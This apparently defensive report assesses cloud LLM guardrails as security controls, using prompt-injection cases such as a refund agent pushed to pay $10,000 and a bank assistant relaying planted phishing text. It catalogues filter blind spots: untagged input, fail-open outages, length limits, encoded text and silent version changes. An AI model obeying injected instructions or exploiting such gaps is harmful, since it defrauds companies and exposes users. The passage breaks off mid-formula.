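# The reliability of provider-level LLM guardrails as a primary security control

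## What is a provider-level guardrail, and what would it mean to rely on one?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it, one fragment at a time. Companies build chatbots, email assistants and customer-service systems on LLMs, and they want to stop some text from entering or leaving the model, such as requests for help with a crime, abuse, private data, and instructions that an outsider has planted to take over the system. A guardrail is a filter outside the model that inspects inputs and outputs and can block or alter them. A company can write its own or rent one, such as Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's Prompt Shields or Google's Model Armor, from a cloud provider. With a provider-level guardrail, the provider builds, runs and updates the filter, and the customer configures it.

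How far a customer can trust the filter depends heavily on what the system behind it can do. A useful example is a customer-service agent that reads incoming email, looks up customer records and can issue refunds. ("Agent" here means a model with tools attached, so that its output can trigger actions.) In August 2026, Google published a demonstration of an attack on a very similar system. A customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000 and to run code that would expose secret keys on the server (Help Net Security, *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*, 2026). The scenario is plausible. According to *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025), customer-service agents increasingly decide refunds, rebookings and billing disputes, and a small fraction of users can talk them into concessions that nobody authorised.

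### Training, filters and permissions

Suppose the $10,000 request arrives. The model might refuse it, because developers use alignment training to teach models to refuse harmful requests. The guardrail might block either the incoming email or the model's response. Or the payment system might reject the payment, because the agent's account isn't allowed to pay out more than the customer spent. These safeguards operate in different places and fail for different reasons, though people often confuse them.

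Unlike alignment training, a guardrail filters text without changing the model. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a comparison by Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, notes a practical advantage of this approach, which is that an operator can update the filter without retraining anything. Both methods still depend on either the model or the filter recognising from the text that something is wrong.

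Permissions involve no such judgement. In Google's training exercise *Build a Secure Agent with Model Armor and Identity*, developers put a Model Armor filter on everything that enters and leaves a customer-service agent. They separately set access rules that confine the agent to a single customer-service dataset. If a request for the administrators' audit logs gets past the filter, the agent's account still can't open the logs.

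Developers usually give a model a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that it reads before anything else. They may include an instruction that the agent must never refund more than the order's value. This looks like a permission but isn't one, and Help Net Security reports that Google's design does not treat such an instruction as a hard boundary. An attacker's text can override it, and the next model update can change how the model responds to it.

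### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the rules of the system they are using by writing a prompt that gets the model to produce what its makers built it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. The user gets the output they wanted, and any victim is a third party.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user trying to override the developer's instructions, such as a customer who attacks a company by typing a demand for $10,000 into its support chat. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places the text in a document, web page, email or tool result. NIST, the US standards institute, observes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) that indirect attacks in many cases harm the system's own user.

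A test at the Dutch bank Bunq is an example of the indirect kind. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attacker who only sent the victim €0.02, with instructions in the transfer's description field. When the victim later asked the bank's assistant for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant read the description along with everything else and became a channel for a phishing attack. The source is a security firm's account of its own work for a client, and it reports a flaw found in testing, with no theft. But the mechanism is simple enough that there's little reason to doubt it.

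The terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" overlap in practice. NIST classes jailbreaks as one type of direct prompting attack, and Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The difference matters for the refund agent because its email comes from outsiders, so most of the threats it faces are indirect injections. The attacker doesn't need forbidden content, since a polite, ordinary-looking message is enough if it gets the agent to issue a payment.

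### Why a model follows the wrong text

Older telephone networks carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, so someone who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) compares prompt injection to this flaw. Whistling stopped working in the 1980s, when a new standard moved the control signals to a separate channel.

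Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection, and a similar fix. An attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a name, and the database runs it. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which mark the field as data so that the database engine cannot run it as a command.

Language models have no inner distinction between data and instructions. The system prompt, the customer's email, the database record and the model's own earlier output all reach the model as one stream of text, and the model only predicts what comes next. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may act on it. David C thinks there is a good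 chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection, because models lack that distinction.

Developers do try to supply one by wrapping each piece of text in tags that mark its role (user, tool output and so on) and training the model to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity to measure which role it assigns to a piece of text. They found that style tends to override the tag, so text that sounds like a user registers as user text even when the tag marks it as a web page. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but a steep one, and it fits David C's account well.

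A guardrail tries to recognise hostile text before it reaches the model, or harmful output before it reaches anyone else, but it doesn't make the model any harder to confuse.

It is less clear how often attackers exploit the weakness. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, put prompt injection at the top of its 2026 list of risks to LLM applications, for the third year running. But a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because teams defend hard against injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but it would be hard to disprove. The ranking is best read as practitioners' judgement of what could happen.

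### The primary-control test

A control is primary if its failure alone lets the harm happen. A guardrail is therefore a primary control if nothing else would stop the harm when the guardrail fails once.

For the refund agent, the answer depends on what limits its payments. If the agent can send any sum to any account, then once a hostile email gets past the filter, the only remaining protection is the chance that the model refuses. That chance offers less protection than it appears to, because the attacker wrote the email to get past both the filter and the model, and NIST warns that detection systems may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor. A guardrail backed up only by the model's possible refusal is therefore the primary control for most practical purposes. If the payment code rejects any refund above the order value, the same guardrail, unchanged, is no longer the primary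 control against the $10,000 refund. It may still be the primary control against other harms, such as an insulting reply. The test therefore applies to one harm at a time and can give different answers for the same system.

The payment rule is a deterministic control because ordinary code or permissions enforce it and the result doesn't depend on a model. A guardrail that classifies text is probabilistic. It makes an attack less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that any particular attack will be stopped. Microsoft (2025) draws this distinction when describing its own defences and classes its Prompt Shields filter as probabilistic. It prefers deterministic defences where they exist because they give hard guarantees, and it designs its systems so that an injection that gets past the filter should still do no damage. According to the product documentation, Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*,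 the filter may miss attacks and customers should always add further layers of validation.

Deterministic controls can't cover everything, because someone has to be able to write each rule as code. "No refund above the order value" takes one line, but "no rude replies" can't be written as code. Neither can "no emails that contain an injection", and Microsoft calls deterministic detection of indirect injection an open research problem. A rule also guarantees only what it states, so a customer who lies about a damaged parcel can collect $149 without breaking any limit.

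### Counting the failures

Suppose the refund agent receives 10,000 harmless emails in a month, plus 200 attacks. (The numbers are invented.)

The guardrail blocks 50 of the harmless emails, so those customers get no answer to their ordinary complaints. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it blocks, is 0.5%. It also lets 20 of the 200 attacks through, so its false negative rate, the share of attacks that it misses, is 10%. A stricter setting will usually catch more attacks but also block more harmless emails.

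A missed attack can still come to nothing. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, write the condition for a successful jailbreak as

Assess(G, P) = allow and JUDGE(R, goal) = True,

where G is the guardrail, P the prompt and R the model's response. The guardrail has to pass the prompt, and the response has to achieve the attacker's goal. For a filter on outputs, R takes the place of P in the first half. The same logic carries over to injection. If the model goes along with 6 of the 20 emails that got through, and no other control steps in, the attack success rate is 6 out of 200, or 3% of attempts:

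attack success rate = false negative rate × share of missed attacks that the model carries out = 10% × 30% = 3%.

The attack success rate depends on whether it counts attempts or frauds. Suppose the 200 emails were ten attempts at each of 20 frauds, and the six successes fell on five of those frauds. The rate would be 3% of attempts but 25% of frauds, which is about eight times as high.

Each of these rates also depends on the attacks used to measure it. A static test runs a fixed set of attacks through the filter. An adaptive attacker observes how the defence responds and changes the attack accordingly. For example, a fraudster who gets no reply to one email might reword it and try again until a refund arrives. A filter that misses 10% of a fixed set may miss far more of what an adaptive attacker eventually sends.

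### How reliable is reliable enough?

A lot could go wrong with the refund agent, and the possible harms are very unequal:

- It could send a rude or silly reply. Ho, in *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, mentions a customer-service tool that someone coaxes into offensive content.
- It could grant a small concession that company policy forbids, the kind of loss Zhang studies.
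- If it can send email, it could send phishing links to other customers or to staff. Microsoft points out that such messages pass the standard checks for forged senders, since they really do come from the legitimate account.
- It could look up customer records and pass them to the attacker. The company can't get them back afterwards.
- It could pay out money, once or many times over.

If a company faces N attacks a month, a share s of them succeed, and each success costs c, it should expect to lose roughly N × s × c a month. Suppose it faces 200 attacks a month and will accept a monthly loss of $1,000 from each type of harm. If each rude reply causes $50 of embarrassment, the company can tolerate an attack success rate of 10%. If each fraudulent refund costs $10,000, the tolerable rate drops to 0.05%, or one attempt in 2,000. If one success exposes the whole customer database, at a cost of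 $1 million, it drops to one in 200,000. The agent above has a 3% attack success rate, which is well below the limit for the first harm but 60 times too high for the second and 6,000 times too high for the third.

This makes the filter look better than it is, because it holds N and s fixed. People can earn money from a refund but not from a rude reply, so those who find that the agent can be talked into a refund will come back, bring others and work on getting past the filter.

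A company can reasonably make the guardrail its primary control against rude replies, because a miss does little harm and no simple rule would work better. For large payments and bulk data, it needs a good answer to what else would stop the harm. Even with other controls in place, some risk remains, known as residual risk. David C advises that a system whose security can't tolerate this risk may not be a good use for a language model.

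## How do the services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google work, and what do they leave uninspected?

If the company behind the refund agent rents a guardrail from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whether anything inspects the $10,000 email depends on how the company has configured the service and what its own code does with the result. The providers document many of the gaps, but often in a note on a page about another topic.

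### One email through Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs Bedrock, a service through which customers call language models. A Bedrock guardrail is a set of policies, and each policy looks for one kind of problem, such as violent content, a topic the customer has ruled out, personal data or a particular word. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a request takes this path:

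1. Bedrock checks the input against all the policies in parallel, which is faster than checking them one by one.
2. If a policy flags the input, Bedrock discards the model call and returns a message that the customer wrote in advance.
3. If no policy flags it, the model writes a response, and Bedrock checks that too.
4. If a policy flags the response, Bedrock replaces it with the prepared message or, for sensitive information, masks the offending part. Otherwise the response goes back unchanged.

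The prompt-attack filter is the policy that matters most for the refund email. It looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections, and for attempts to extract the system prompt on the Standard tier only. The customer sets the filter's strength, from none to high, and chooses whether it blocks attacks or only reports them.

A developer's system prompt may tell the model that it is a polite banking assistant, and an attacker may tell it that it is a chemistry expert. Both are instructions, and the wording doesn't show which one is legitimate. Developers therefore put tags around the text that comes from users, and Bedrock's prompt attack filter examines only the tagged text. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that the filter does nothing if the tags are missing when a developer calls the model through InvokeModel or its streaming version. With either method, if the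 developer pastes a customer's email into the prompt and forgets the tags, the filter won't check the email for attacks, even at its highest strength. Tests with ordinary messages won't reveal the mistake, because harmless email gets through either way.

The developer also has to decide what counts as user input. AWS defines prompt attacks as user prompts, but the refund agent also reads order notes, customer records and attachments, and an outsider may have written parts of any of them.

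Many chatbots stream their replies, showing each piece of text as the model produces it, and customers can choose when Bedrock scans that text. By default, Bedrock scans each piece before releasing it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) also describes an asynchronous mode, which sends the text immediately and scans it in the background. If the scan finds something to block, Bedrock stops the rest of the reply, but the reader already has the beginning, which could include another customer's address. Bedrock also can't mask sensitive information in this mode.

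### Classifiers, patterns and proofs

Most of these filters are classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a group of classifiers that grade hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content on a four-level severity scale, and a separate yes-or-no classifier for jailbreaks. A classifier can detect an attack with new wording, but nobody can list in advance which attacks it will miss.

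Pattern matching is narrower and more predictable. Bedrock customers can ban words or write a regular expression, a formula that describes the form of text, to catch sensitive data such as account numbers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists both custom expressions and ready-made types of sensitive data. A rule for account numbers catches every one in the expected form but misses one spelled out in words. Pattern matching works tolerably for data with a fixed form, which prompt injections don't have.

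Google also uses patterns to make exceptions. Since September 2026, Model Armor customers have been able to list phrases and expressions that the filter wrongly treats as attacks, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. The feature, which launched as a preview, lets harmless emails through, but a rule that is too broad would also let attacks through.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks use formal logic to determine whether an agent's reply is consistent with a customer's rules. The customer uploads a document of rules, such as a refund policy. Language models turn it into logical rules and a list of variables, which the customer reviews and tests. When the agent drafts a reply, a language model translates it into those variables so that it can be checked against the logical rules.

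For the refund agent, one rule might be

refund ≤ order value.

If the draft reply confirms a $10,000 refund on a $149 order, the translation gives refund = 10,000 and order value = 149, which contradicts the rule. The check reports that the reply is invalid and names the rule it breaks, an explanation that a content classifier doesn't provide.

AWS's Automated Reasoning checks apply exact logic to premises that a model supplies, so they aren't a deterministic control, even though they contain a proof. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* acknowledges that accuracy depends on the translation into logic, and that a "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. In AWS's example, a student claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The claim may pass if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine.

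AWS also states that the checks give no protection against prompt injection. They validate whatever text they receive, so if an attacker's email has made the agent treat the order as worth $10,000, a $10,000 refund complies with the policy. They report findings without blocking anything, work only in US English, and can't handle streamed replies. For the refund limit, a line of payment code that reads the order value from the database is simpler and stronger. Automated Reasoning is more useful where many rules interact, as in insurance eligibility, and the harm to prevent is a wrong answer.

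### Microsoft: users, documents and tools

Microsoft's Prompt Shields has one detector for attacks that a user types and another for instructions that a third party hides in a document. According to Microsoft's product guide, the document detector looks for commands to steal data, defraud the user or spread malware, among other things.

The refund email could go to either detector. A developer might treat it as the user's message, since a customer wrote it, or as a document attached to the instruction "answer this email". In the classic version of Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, the filter checks the latest user message by default. The developer must mark documents with special tags and turn on the document detector, which Microsoft describes as optional, to have them checked for indirect attacks. Microsoft's list of default policies for text models includes user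 prompt attacks but not indirect ones. A company that accepts the defaults may therefore lack the detector designed for the refund agent's main threat.

Agents give attackers more places to put hostile text, and Microsoft lets customers scan an agent's traffic at four points:

- the user's input, such as the email;
- the tool call, such as the refund that the agent proposes to issue;
- the tool response, such as the customer record that comes back from the database;
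- the final output, such as the reply to the customer.

In the Bunq test, the hostile text arrived in a tool response, so a check on user input alone would have missed it. But agent guardrails are still in preview and cover only agents built in Foundry's Agent Service.

Customers can also easily lose protection by accident, because an agent's guardrail fully replaces the guardrail of the model it uses. In Microsoft's example, the model has one setting for violent content, and the agent's guardrail has a different setting for input and output but none for tools. Only the agent's settings apply, so the tool traffic isn't scanned. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the model's, so a customer still has to check that the inherited guardrail covers tool calls and responses.

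Unlike the two detectors, Spotlighting is meant to make the model less likely to follow hostile text, whether or not the text has been recognised as hostile. It is a preview feature and is off by default. The service re-encodes documents before they reach the model so that they look different from the user's and developer's instructions and the model treats them as less trustworthy. When Microsoft introduced Spotlighting, it acknowledged that indirect attacks are hard to prevent with traditional filters alone.

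Spotlighting changes a document's style as well as labelling it, which should help if style tends to override role tags, as Ye and colleagues found. However, encoded documents take up more of the model's input, so large ones may no longer fit, and responses occasionally mention the encoding, which can confuse users. Spotlighting is also unavailable for Foundry agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot if they follow injected instructions.

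Microsoft's task adherence feature is designed to detect when an agent's tool calls don't match what the user wanted and to explain the mismatch. According to Microsoft's announcement, the application can then block the call, log it or ask a person to approve it. This should help in a case like Bunq's if the user asks for a list of transactions and the agent starts to send money. It may help much less with the refund email, because a customer who demands $10,000 and receives $10,000 has got what they asked for. To detect the problem, the feature would need data on what the customer was owed.

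### Google: a verdict that other software must enforce

A Model Armor customer writes a template that lists the filters to run and sets the confidence level at which each one flags content. The filters cover prompt injections and jailbreaks, harmful content, sensitive data and malicious links. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends separate templates for prompts and responses because their risks differ.

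Google's service has three confidence thresholds. "High" flags only near-certain violations, "medium and above" flags more, and "low and above" flags anything slightly suspicious. Google suggests starting injection detection at "medium and above", or at "high" for applications like Gemini Enterprise, its workplace assistant, to avoid false positives. It says "low and above" may suit cases where missing an injection would be critical.

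The recommended starting point therefore favours letting harmless requests through, which is sensible for most chatbots. A company that relies on the filter to stop large payments might want the lowest threshold, but the filter would then block more harmless emails from customers. If the change raised the refund agent's false positive rate from 0.5% to 5% (an invented figure), 500 of its 10,000 harmless emails would go unanswered each month.

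The same setting name can mean different things at different providers. "High" gives the most filtering in Bedrock but the least in Model Armor, where the filter acts only on high-confidence detections. In Foundry's content filters, "high" flags only the most severe content, yet Microsoft's guide labels that setting "most restrictive" and labels "low", which flags more, "least restrictive". A company that moved from Amazon to Google and kept everything on "high" would unintentionally weaken its protection.

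Model Armor can run in two modes. "Inspect only" records violations and lets the traffic continue, which is useful for trying out a new policy. Unless the customer has turned on logging, this mode neither blocks nor records anything. In "Inspect and block" mode, Model Armor returns a verdict, but the service that called it has to stop the request. If the refund company's own code calls Model Armor and ignores a verdict of "attack", the attack goes through.

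Google also offers ready-made connections that act on the verdict, including one that protects Gemini models on its agent platform. When a customer turns that connection on for a whole project with Google's standard command, it starts in inspect-only mode, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. The connection doesn't screen documents or uploaded files such as PDFs, so customers have to call Model Armor directly to screen those.

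Large companies often want a minimum level of protection that no single team can drop. Model Armor has "floor settings" for this, but on the Gemini connection, a template named in an individual request overrides the floor setting for that request. When settings at different levels of a company conflict, the lower one takes precedence, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor floor settings*, so a project's setting overrides that of the folder above it. Since October 2026, companies have also been able to enforce a minimum through an organisation-wide policy that requires every new or updated template to include certain filters.

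### Text that goes through unread

Model Armor examines each prompt and each response separately and keeps no record of the conversation. If a fraudster builds up a false story over five emails that each look innocent, the filter classifies each email without seeing the others. To have the whole exchange examined together, the developer must send it as one text.

Model Armor also does not decode encoded text. If someone encodes an instruction, the filter checks only the encoded version, but a language model may be able to read the original instruction. Microsoft lists encoding among the classes of attack that Prompt Shields recognises, but the list includes no figure for how often detection succeeds.

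Length is another limit, and here old copies of Google's documentation give conflicting figures. Google counts length in tokens, which are fragments of about four characters each. The release notes settle the matter, because Google has raised the limit for injection detection twice:

| From | Limit for injection detection | If the text is longer and the filter finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 2,000 tokens | Lower accuracy, with no error |
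| July 2025 | 10,000 tokens | A "skipped" result |
| August 2026 | 65,536 tokens | A "skipped" result |

The current limit is therefore 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters. Google Cloud's current list of limits gives the same figure, with no limit for text streamed in real time. The description of the 2,000-token filter comes from Google Cloud's mid-2025 documentation. At that time, the filter could miss a hostile instruction deep inside a long contract, and the customer got no warning. Hardly any email will reach today's limit, but an attachment might. Model Armor doesn't scan files above 4 MB.

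The "skipped" result is an improvement, but the customer's code has to handle it properly. A developer might well write a rule that blocks a text if the filter finds a match and lets everything else through, including texts the filter skipped. It is safer to let a text through only if the filter returns "no match". This matters more when the customer has set exclusion rules. On texts above about 130,000 tokens, Model Armor can then return "skipped" even after it has found a match, because it can't apply those exclusions to the whole text.

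Model Armor accepts only three image formats, checks one image per request and doesn't examine images inside files. It also doesn't support prompts that combine text and an image, so if a customer complained about a damaged parcel and attached a photo, the refund company would have to separate the two and have each checked. Microsoft's filters don't cover the prompts and outputs of audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text.

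Microsoft trained and tested Prompt Shields on eight languages: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. Google tested its injection and harmful-content filters on the same eight (Mandarin, in the case of Chinese) plus Korean. Both companies warn that quality may vary in other languages. Dutch is on neither list, so a bank like Bunq would have to test a filter in Dutch before relying on it to protect Dutch-speaking customers, even if it worked well in English.

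A company that uses a setting to keep its data in one region for privacy reasons can lose its injection filter as a result. When Google introduced stricter data-residency rules for Melbourne and Seoul in August 2026, customers who required their data to stay in those regions could use only the sensitive-data filter. Google added injection detection in Melbourne under those rules in late September.

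### When the filter doesn't run

Microsoft's content filter fails open. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering, and the customer's software receives the usual success code. The only sign is an error message where the filter's results would normally be, which Microsoft advises developers to check for. Software that checks only the success code will treat the unfiltered response like any other, but customers can make their systems fail closed by discarding any response that contains this error message.

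In Google's connection to Gemini, the platform likewise skips the check and continues if Model Armor is unavailable in the region, is temporarily unreachable or has an internal error. Google acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts and responses. AWS's description of the path through Bedrock doesn't cover outages, so Bedrock customers should ask what happens during one.

Failing open is a reasonable choice for a chatbot whose worst likely failure is a rude reply, since an outage in the filter would otherwise silence the whole service. For payments, even a small share of unfiltered requests can matter. Suppose the filter fails to run on one request in 500, catches every attack that it does inspect, and the model obeys 30% of the attacks that reach it, as in the earlier example. (The outage figure is invented.) The attack success rate is then

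0.2% × 30% = 0.06% of attempts.

This is already above the 0.05% that the company could tolerate for $10,000 refunds, although the filter has not misclassified a single attack.

### What the providers promise and what they leave to the customer

AWS advertises that Bedrock Guardrails helps customers block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content (text and images), and that its Automated Reasoning checks identify correct model responses with "up to 99%" accuracy.

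AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) uses the 99% figure for detecting correct responses, not for stopping attacks, and AWS says the feature offers no protection against injection. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the figure in June 2026. The figure also doesn't measure how many factually wrong responses get through, since a check that approved everything would recognise every correct response. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), the quality of validation also depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

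AWS's 88% figure is closer to what a security team wants to know, but "up to" makes it a best case, so at least 12% of harmful content gets through. The figure covers harmful content in general, including hate speech and violence, and AWS gives no separate figure for injections. If the refund agent's filter blocked 88% of injections and the model again obeyed 30% of those the filter missed, the attack success rate would be 12% × 30% = 3.6%, which is 72 times the tolerable rate for $10,000 refunds.

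Google and Microsoft make broader claims without giving numbers. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* says the product "proactively identifies and blocks" sophisticated injections and jailbreaks, and Microsoft's *Foundry Safety* offers "robust guardrails". Google's release notes describe successive updates as improving detection or reducing false positives, but give no rates from before or after. Customers who want a block rate have to find an outside test or run their own.

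The providers are more cautious about responsibility in their documentation than in their advertising. AWS's *Prompt injection security* states that responsibility for preventing vulnerabilities like prompt injection "lies with the customer". Under what AWS calls its shared responsibility model, AWS secures the data centres, the hardware and the Bedrock service itself, and customers secure the applications they build on top. Customers can use a guardrail "to help protect" those applications. Microsoft likewise advises customers always to add further validation layers, as mentioned earlier. Google tells customers to test their settings on representative examples of good and bad traffic and to keep monitoring the filter in production. None of this directly contradicts the advertising, but a company that reads only the advertising will expect more of the filter than the providers do.

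AWS defends its division of labour by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. It supplies a secure database engine, and its customers are responsible for preventing SQL injection in their own code. The comparison fairly describes who does what, but Bedrock customers have no fix for prompt injection as reliable as parameterised queries are for SQL injection and, if David C is right, may never have one.

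The comparison also affects AWS's practical advice, which includes using parameterised queries and removing or escaping special characters. Those measures protect databases, but they do little about an email that asks for $10,000 in plain English. AWS also recommends least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs. This does help, because it limits what the agent can do if it follows the email's instructions.

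### A filter that changes after the test

AWS periodically updates the models behind Bedrock's guardrail policies to deal with new attacks. The updates apply automatically, so a company may be running a different guardrail today from the one it tested last month. AWS recommends that customers keep testing.

Automatic updates are mostly good, because attackers find new methods and a filter that never changed would gradually fall behind. But an update that improves the filter on average can make it worse against particular attacks. Suppose the refund company runs its 200 saved attacks in October and the filter misses 20. After an update, the filter catches 16 of those 20 but misses 6 that it used to catch. It now misses 10 in total, so its false negative rate has fallen from 10% to 5%, and the provider can truthfully report better detection. But six attacks that the company had good reason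 to consider blocked now get through, and any one of them could produce a $10,000 refund. Updates meant to reduce false positives deserve particular attention, because a filter that flags less harmless text may also flag fewer attacks.

According to Google Cloud's *Set the filter version*, customers can choose between following a label and naming a version. A template that specifies neither follows the "Stable" label and moves to a new version whenever Google promotes one, while a template that names a version is supposed to behave the same way until that version retires.

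Google has changed a Model Armor filter without changing its version number. It released version 4 on September 18, 2026, and in October Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* listed only that release under the number. On November 12, Google changed the injection filter to catch more indirect injections, attacks involving tool calls and jailbreaks, and the history listed this change as a second entry under version 4. The changes are welcome, but a customer who chose version 4 in October to keep the filter constant had a different filter by mid-November.

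Version 4 was labeled "Latest" at the time, and Google warns that "Latest" changes often. A customer who values consistency is probably better off with version 3, which became "Stable" in most regions on September 18. But three weeks later, Google added enhanced injection detection for emails, documents and other Workspace content to version 3 and later versions, for customers on its US and EU multi-region endpoints.

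Naming a version in a Model Armor template also works only temporarily, because Google retires an old version 90 days after a new one becomes "Stable". Versions 1 and 2 are due to retire on December 17, 2026. If a template still names one of them after that date, Model Armor will use the "Stable" version instead.

Each Model Armor response includes the version number of the filter that produced it, which customers can log to detect version changes. On November 12, the filter changed without a new version number, so the log would not have shown the change. AWS's guidance for agents recommends a more dependable method: record a baseline for detection and false positives, then rerun the tests automatically during development. It also recommends separate sets of tests for attacks that unfold over several turns or pass from one agent to another. The refund company would therefore keep the 200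 attacks and a sample of harmless emails from the first test, and rerun both on a schedule even when nobody has announced an update.

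## How well do guardrails score on fixed sets of attacks?

The refund company's 200 saved attacks are a small static test. Security firms, consultants and academics have published larger ones, and some cover the filters that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell. Their results are hard to reconcile. Microsoft's filter blocked at least 95% of attacks in one test and fewer than half in another.

### Three cloud platforms and 123 jailbreaks

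Unit 42 compared the guardrails of three major cloud platforms, which it calls Platforms 1, 2 and 3, in tests run before 10 March 2025. It ran the same language model on all three and turned on every safety filter at its strictest setting, to give each platform its best chance of catching attacks.

It then sent 123 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless prompts, including factual questions, maths problems and requests to review code. The jailbreaks came from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and the team picked only ones that human reviewers judged to have worked before.

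| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks the input filter blocked | 65 of 123 (53%) | 112 of 123 (91%) | 114 of 123 (92%) |
| Harmless prompts the input filter blocked | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) |

Most of the jailbreaks that got through used role play, for instance by asking the model to answer as a character in a story. This was true of 42 of the 51 misses that Unit 42 analysed on Platform 1, 10 of 11 on Platform 2 and 7 of 9 on Platform 3. (The main results imply 58 misses on Platform 1, so the counts don't quite agree, but the ranking is the same either way.)

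The false positives were also mostly confined to code reviews and maths questions. All six on Platform 2 were requests to review harmless code. On Platform 3, 95 of the 131 were maths questions and 25 were code reviews. A shop whose customers never send code might see almost no false positives on Platform 2, while a maths tutoring service would find Platform 3 unusable at this setting.

Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, sells AI security products, so it gains if the built-in filters look weak. But Platform 2 did fairly well, and the platforms are not named, which makes the results less useful for attacking any one rival. A bigger limitation is that all 123 attacks were jailbreaks that fit in a single message from the user. The test did not include instructions hidden in someone else's email or document, which are the main threat to the refund agent.

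### Why the output filters caught so little

When jailbreaks got past the input filter, the output filter blocked only two responses on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. In most of these cases the model had already refused, so there was nothing harmful to block.

Unit 42 also turned the input filters off to test the output filters alone. The model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks and gave harmful responses to the other 14. The output filters caught 9 of these on Platform 1, 13 on Platform 2 and 8 on Platform 3, so between one and six reached the user. Fourteen cases are too few for a precise rate. Catching 9 of 14, for example, is compatible with a true detection rate of anywhere from about 39% to 84%.

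A filter's score alone can therefore be misleading, because the customer needs to know how many attacks it stops that would otherwise have succeeded. Wang and colleagues measured this for several research guardrails, using nine attack methods against the open model Llama-3-8B. Without a guardrail, the attack success rate averaged 23.7% across the methods. Llama Guard, an open filter from Meta, stopped about 30% of the attacks when it checked prompts, but the success rate only fell to 22.7% because nearly all the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway.

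The best performer, GuardReasoner, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It stopped 72% of attacks, but the attack success rate fell by only 43%, to 13.5%. Many of the attacks it missed are spread over several messages, and some of those are especially effective against the model it protects. One such method, which adapts to its target, succeeded 91% of the time without a guardrail and 92% with GuardReasoner.

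The earlier calculation for the refund agent assumed that the model obeys 30% of the attacks that the filter misses. If the company measured that 30% on all attacks, including those the filter catches, it might well underestimate the danger from the ones that get through.

### What 123 prompts can show

Platform 2 blocked 112 of 123 jailbreaks. If those 123 were a random sample from a large pool of similar attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate would run from about 85% to 95%, so the filter might miss anywhere from one attack in 20 to one in seven. Platform 3's interval, about 87% to 96%, overlaps almost entirely with this, so the test is weak evidence that Platform 3 catches more jailbreaks than Platform 2. Platform 1, at about 44% to 61%, is clearly worse than both.

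Even a filter that caught all 123 attacks could have a true miss rate of up to about 2.4%. The refund company can tolerate an attack success rate of 0.05% for $10,000 refunds, so if the model obeys 30% of the attacks that get through, the filter can miss at most about 0.17%. A test of this size is therefore too small to show that a filter is good enough for that job, though it can show that one isn't.

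These intervals only account for sampling error, and the 123 prompts weren't a random sample. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of 33 filters and models, objects to borrowing prompts from collections like JailbreakBench. Researchers built those collections to test language models, and often tuned the attacks against one particular model. A filter's score then partly reflects that model's quirks.

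### Most blocked requests may be harmless

Even with a false positive rate of 0.6%, most of the requests a filter blocks can be harmless. Suppose a service on Platform 2 receives a million requests a day, of which one in a thousand is hostile (both numbers are invented). At Unit 42's rates, the filter would stop about 911 of the 1,000 attacks and miss 89, but it would also block 5,994 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Only 13% of the 6,905 blocked requests would be attacks.

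The general formula is

share of blocks that are attacks = (a × d) / (a × d + (1 − a) × f),

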